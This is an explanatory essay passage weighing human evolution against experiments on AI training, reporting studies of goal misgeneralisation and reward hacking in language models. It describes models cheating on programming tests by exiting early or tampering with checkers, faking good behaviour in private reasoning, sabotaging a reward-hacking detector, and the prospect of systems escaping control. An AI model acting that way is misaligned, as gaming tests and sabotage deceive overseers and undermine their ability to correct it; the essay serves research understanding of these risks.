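Researchers can now train AI systems and see what they pursue. In 2022 Lauro Langosco and colleagues reported training an agent on a video game in which a coin always lay at the far right end of the level. When they moved the coin, the agent often ran past it to the end. It had been rewarded for reaching the coin but had learned to head right. Such a simple agent may never have understood what a coin was, but no one can make that objection about a large language model.

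In November 2025 Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic published a study of reward hacking, in which a model earns reward by exploiting a fault in how its trainers score it. They took a language model that had so far only learned from text and told it about some ways to cheat on programming tests, either in invented documents or in a prompt. They then used reinforcement learning to train it on real programming tasks that Anthropic had used in its own training, selecting tasks where the cheats would work. One cheat made a program exit early in a way that counted as passing.

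The model learned to cheat, as the researchers expected. At about the same point in training, it began to do worse on every test of misalignment. It cooperated with imaginary criminals. When the researchers asked simple questions about its goals, half of its answers involved private reasoning about how to appear well behaved. When they asked it to help write a tool for detecting reward hacking, it tried to sabotage the work 12% of the time. Nobody had rewarded any of this behavior. Safety training on ordinary conversations made the model behave well in conversation, but it still misbehaved on longer tasks it did by itself.

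The team also found that when they told the model during training that cheating was acceptable in this setting, it cheated just as much, but its misbehaviour elsewhere fell by 75% to 90%. They called this inoculation prompting.

The study provides little evidence about how often ordinary training goes wrong, because the researchers taught the model the cheats and chose tasks on which those cheats worked, but it is relevant to the comparison with evolution. The cheating is like the hens' aggression, a bad way to meet the target that someone set. The sabotage is closer to what Yudkowsky and Soares predict, because the model acquired tendencies that training had never rewarded. The spread from one bad habit to others resembles the emergent misalignment that followed training on insecure code. But natural selection has nothing like the remedy, which was a sentence about what the cheating meant.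 With the same reward and the same cheating, the model turned out quite differently depending on that sentence, and a theory based only on the criterion of selection could not have predicted the difference.

*Shallow Beliefs* (2026) tests whether a model can learn the same reassurance in advance. The researchers trained models on about 56,000 invented documents that presented reward hacking as compatible with being well aligned. They then used reinforcement learning on 103 programming problems with incorrect tests, which a model could pass by exiting early or by returning the answers the tests expected. A second version of the problems, with these loopholes closed, served as a control. The documents did not protect the models from emergent misalignment. The result supports the Anthropic team's main finding in a much smaller setting that outsiders can examine, and it suggests that whether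 the reassurance works depends on how and when a model receives it.

Others have studied how models learn to cheat. In *Countdown-Code*, Khalifa and Khan (2026) built a task in which a model could either solve an arithmetic problem or tamper with the program that checked its answer. Models learned to cheat when as few as 1% of the examples in an early stage of training showed cheating. Later reinforcement learning strengthened the habit and spread it to other kinds of task. *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents* (2026) adapted a set of simple grid worlds from 2017 for language models. Reinforcement learning did not stop the models from pursuing flawed rewards, and the paper attributes this to using capable models to optimize a stand-in for the intended goal, regardless of the details of training.

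Deng, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Directional Alignment Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning for Language Models*, give a reason to think the details matter more. They compared training runs on mathematical problems and found that the direction of the parameter updates changed much more in runs that ended in cheating. When they restricted the updates to directions typical of honest runs, the models took longer to start cheating and stayed better at the task. This did not eliminate the cheating, but a fox breeder has no comparable control over mutations.

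### How much one historical case can bear

A participant in the discussion of Cannell's essay separated three claims that people often confuse. The first is that a learner whose reward is *X* will not necessarily want *X*. Human evolution proves this, since one example is enough. The second is that such a learner can never want *X*, which almost nobody believes. The third is that the learner has some specific probability of failing catastrophically to achieve *X* if its makers take no special care. The participant refused to give a general figure for this probability because it depends on the learner.

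A simple calculation shows how little one case can add to the third claim. Someone who knows nothing about how often such learners fail might treat every failure rate from 0 to 100% as equally likely, which gives an expected rate of 50%. One observed failure raises it to about 67%, assuming that AI training is another instance of the same process. If there is only a one-in-five chance that it is, and the case is otherwise uninformative, the estimate rises to only about 53%. Someone who agrees with Cannell that humanity is a success would lower the estimate by the same amount.

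Experiments on AI training can provide better evidence than human evolution because researchers can repeat them and change one thing at a time. MacDiarmid's team changed a sentence in the instructions, and most of the wider misbehaviour disappeared. Nobody can rerun human evolution with a different reward for sugar. Where the two disagree about how current training works, the experiments should count for much more.

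These experiments are also limited because researchers ran them on models they could still inspect, retrain and switch off. *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* is about systems that people can no longer control in these ways, and humanity is the only known case of a mind that became able to overrule the process that made it. Human evolution is therefore a reasonable source of hypotheses about much stronger AI, such as the possibility that good behaviour will last only while circumstances stay familiar. But it doesn't establish how probable any of these hypotheses is, and results from today's models may not carry over to stronger systems either.
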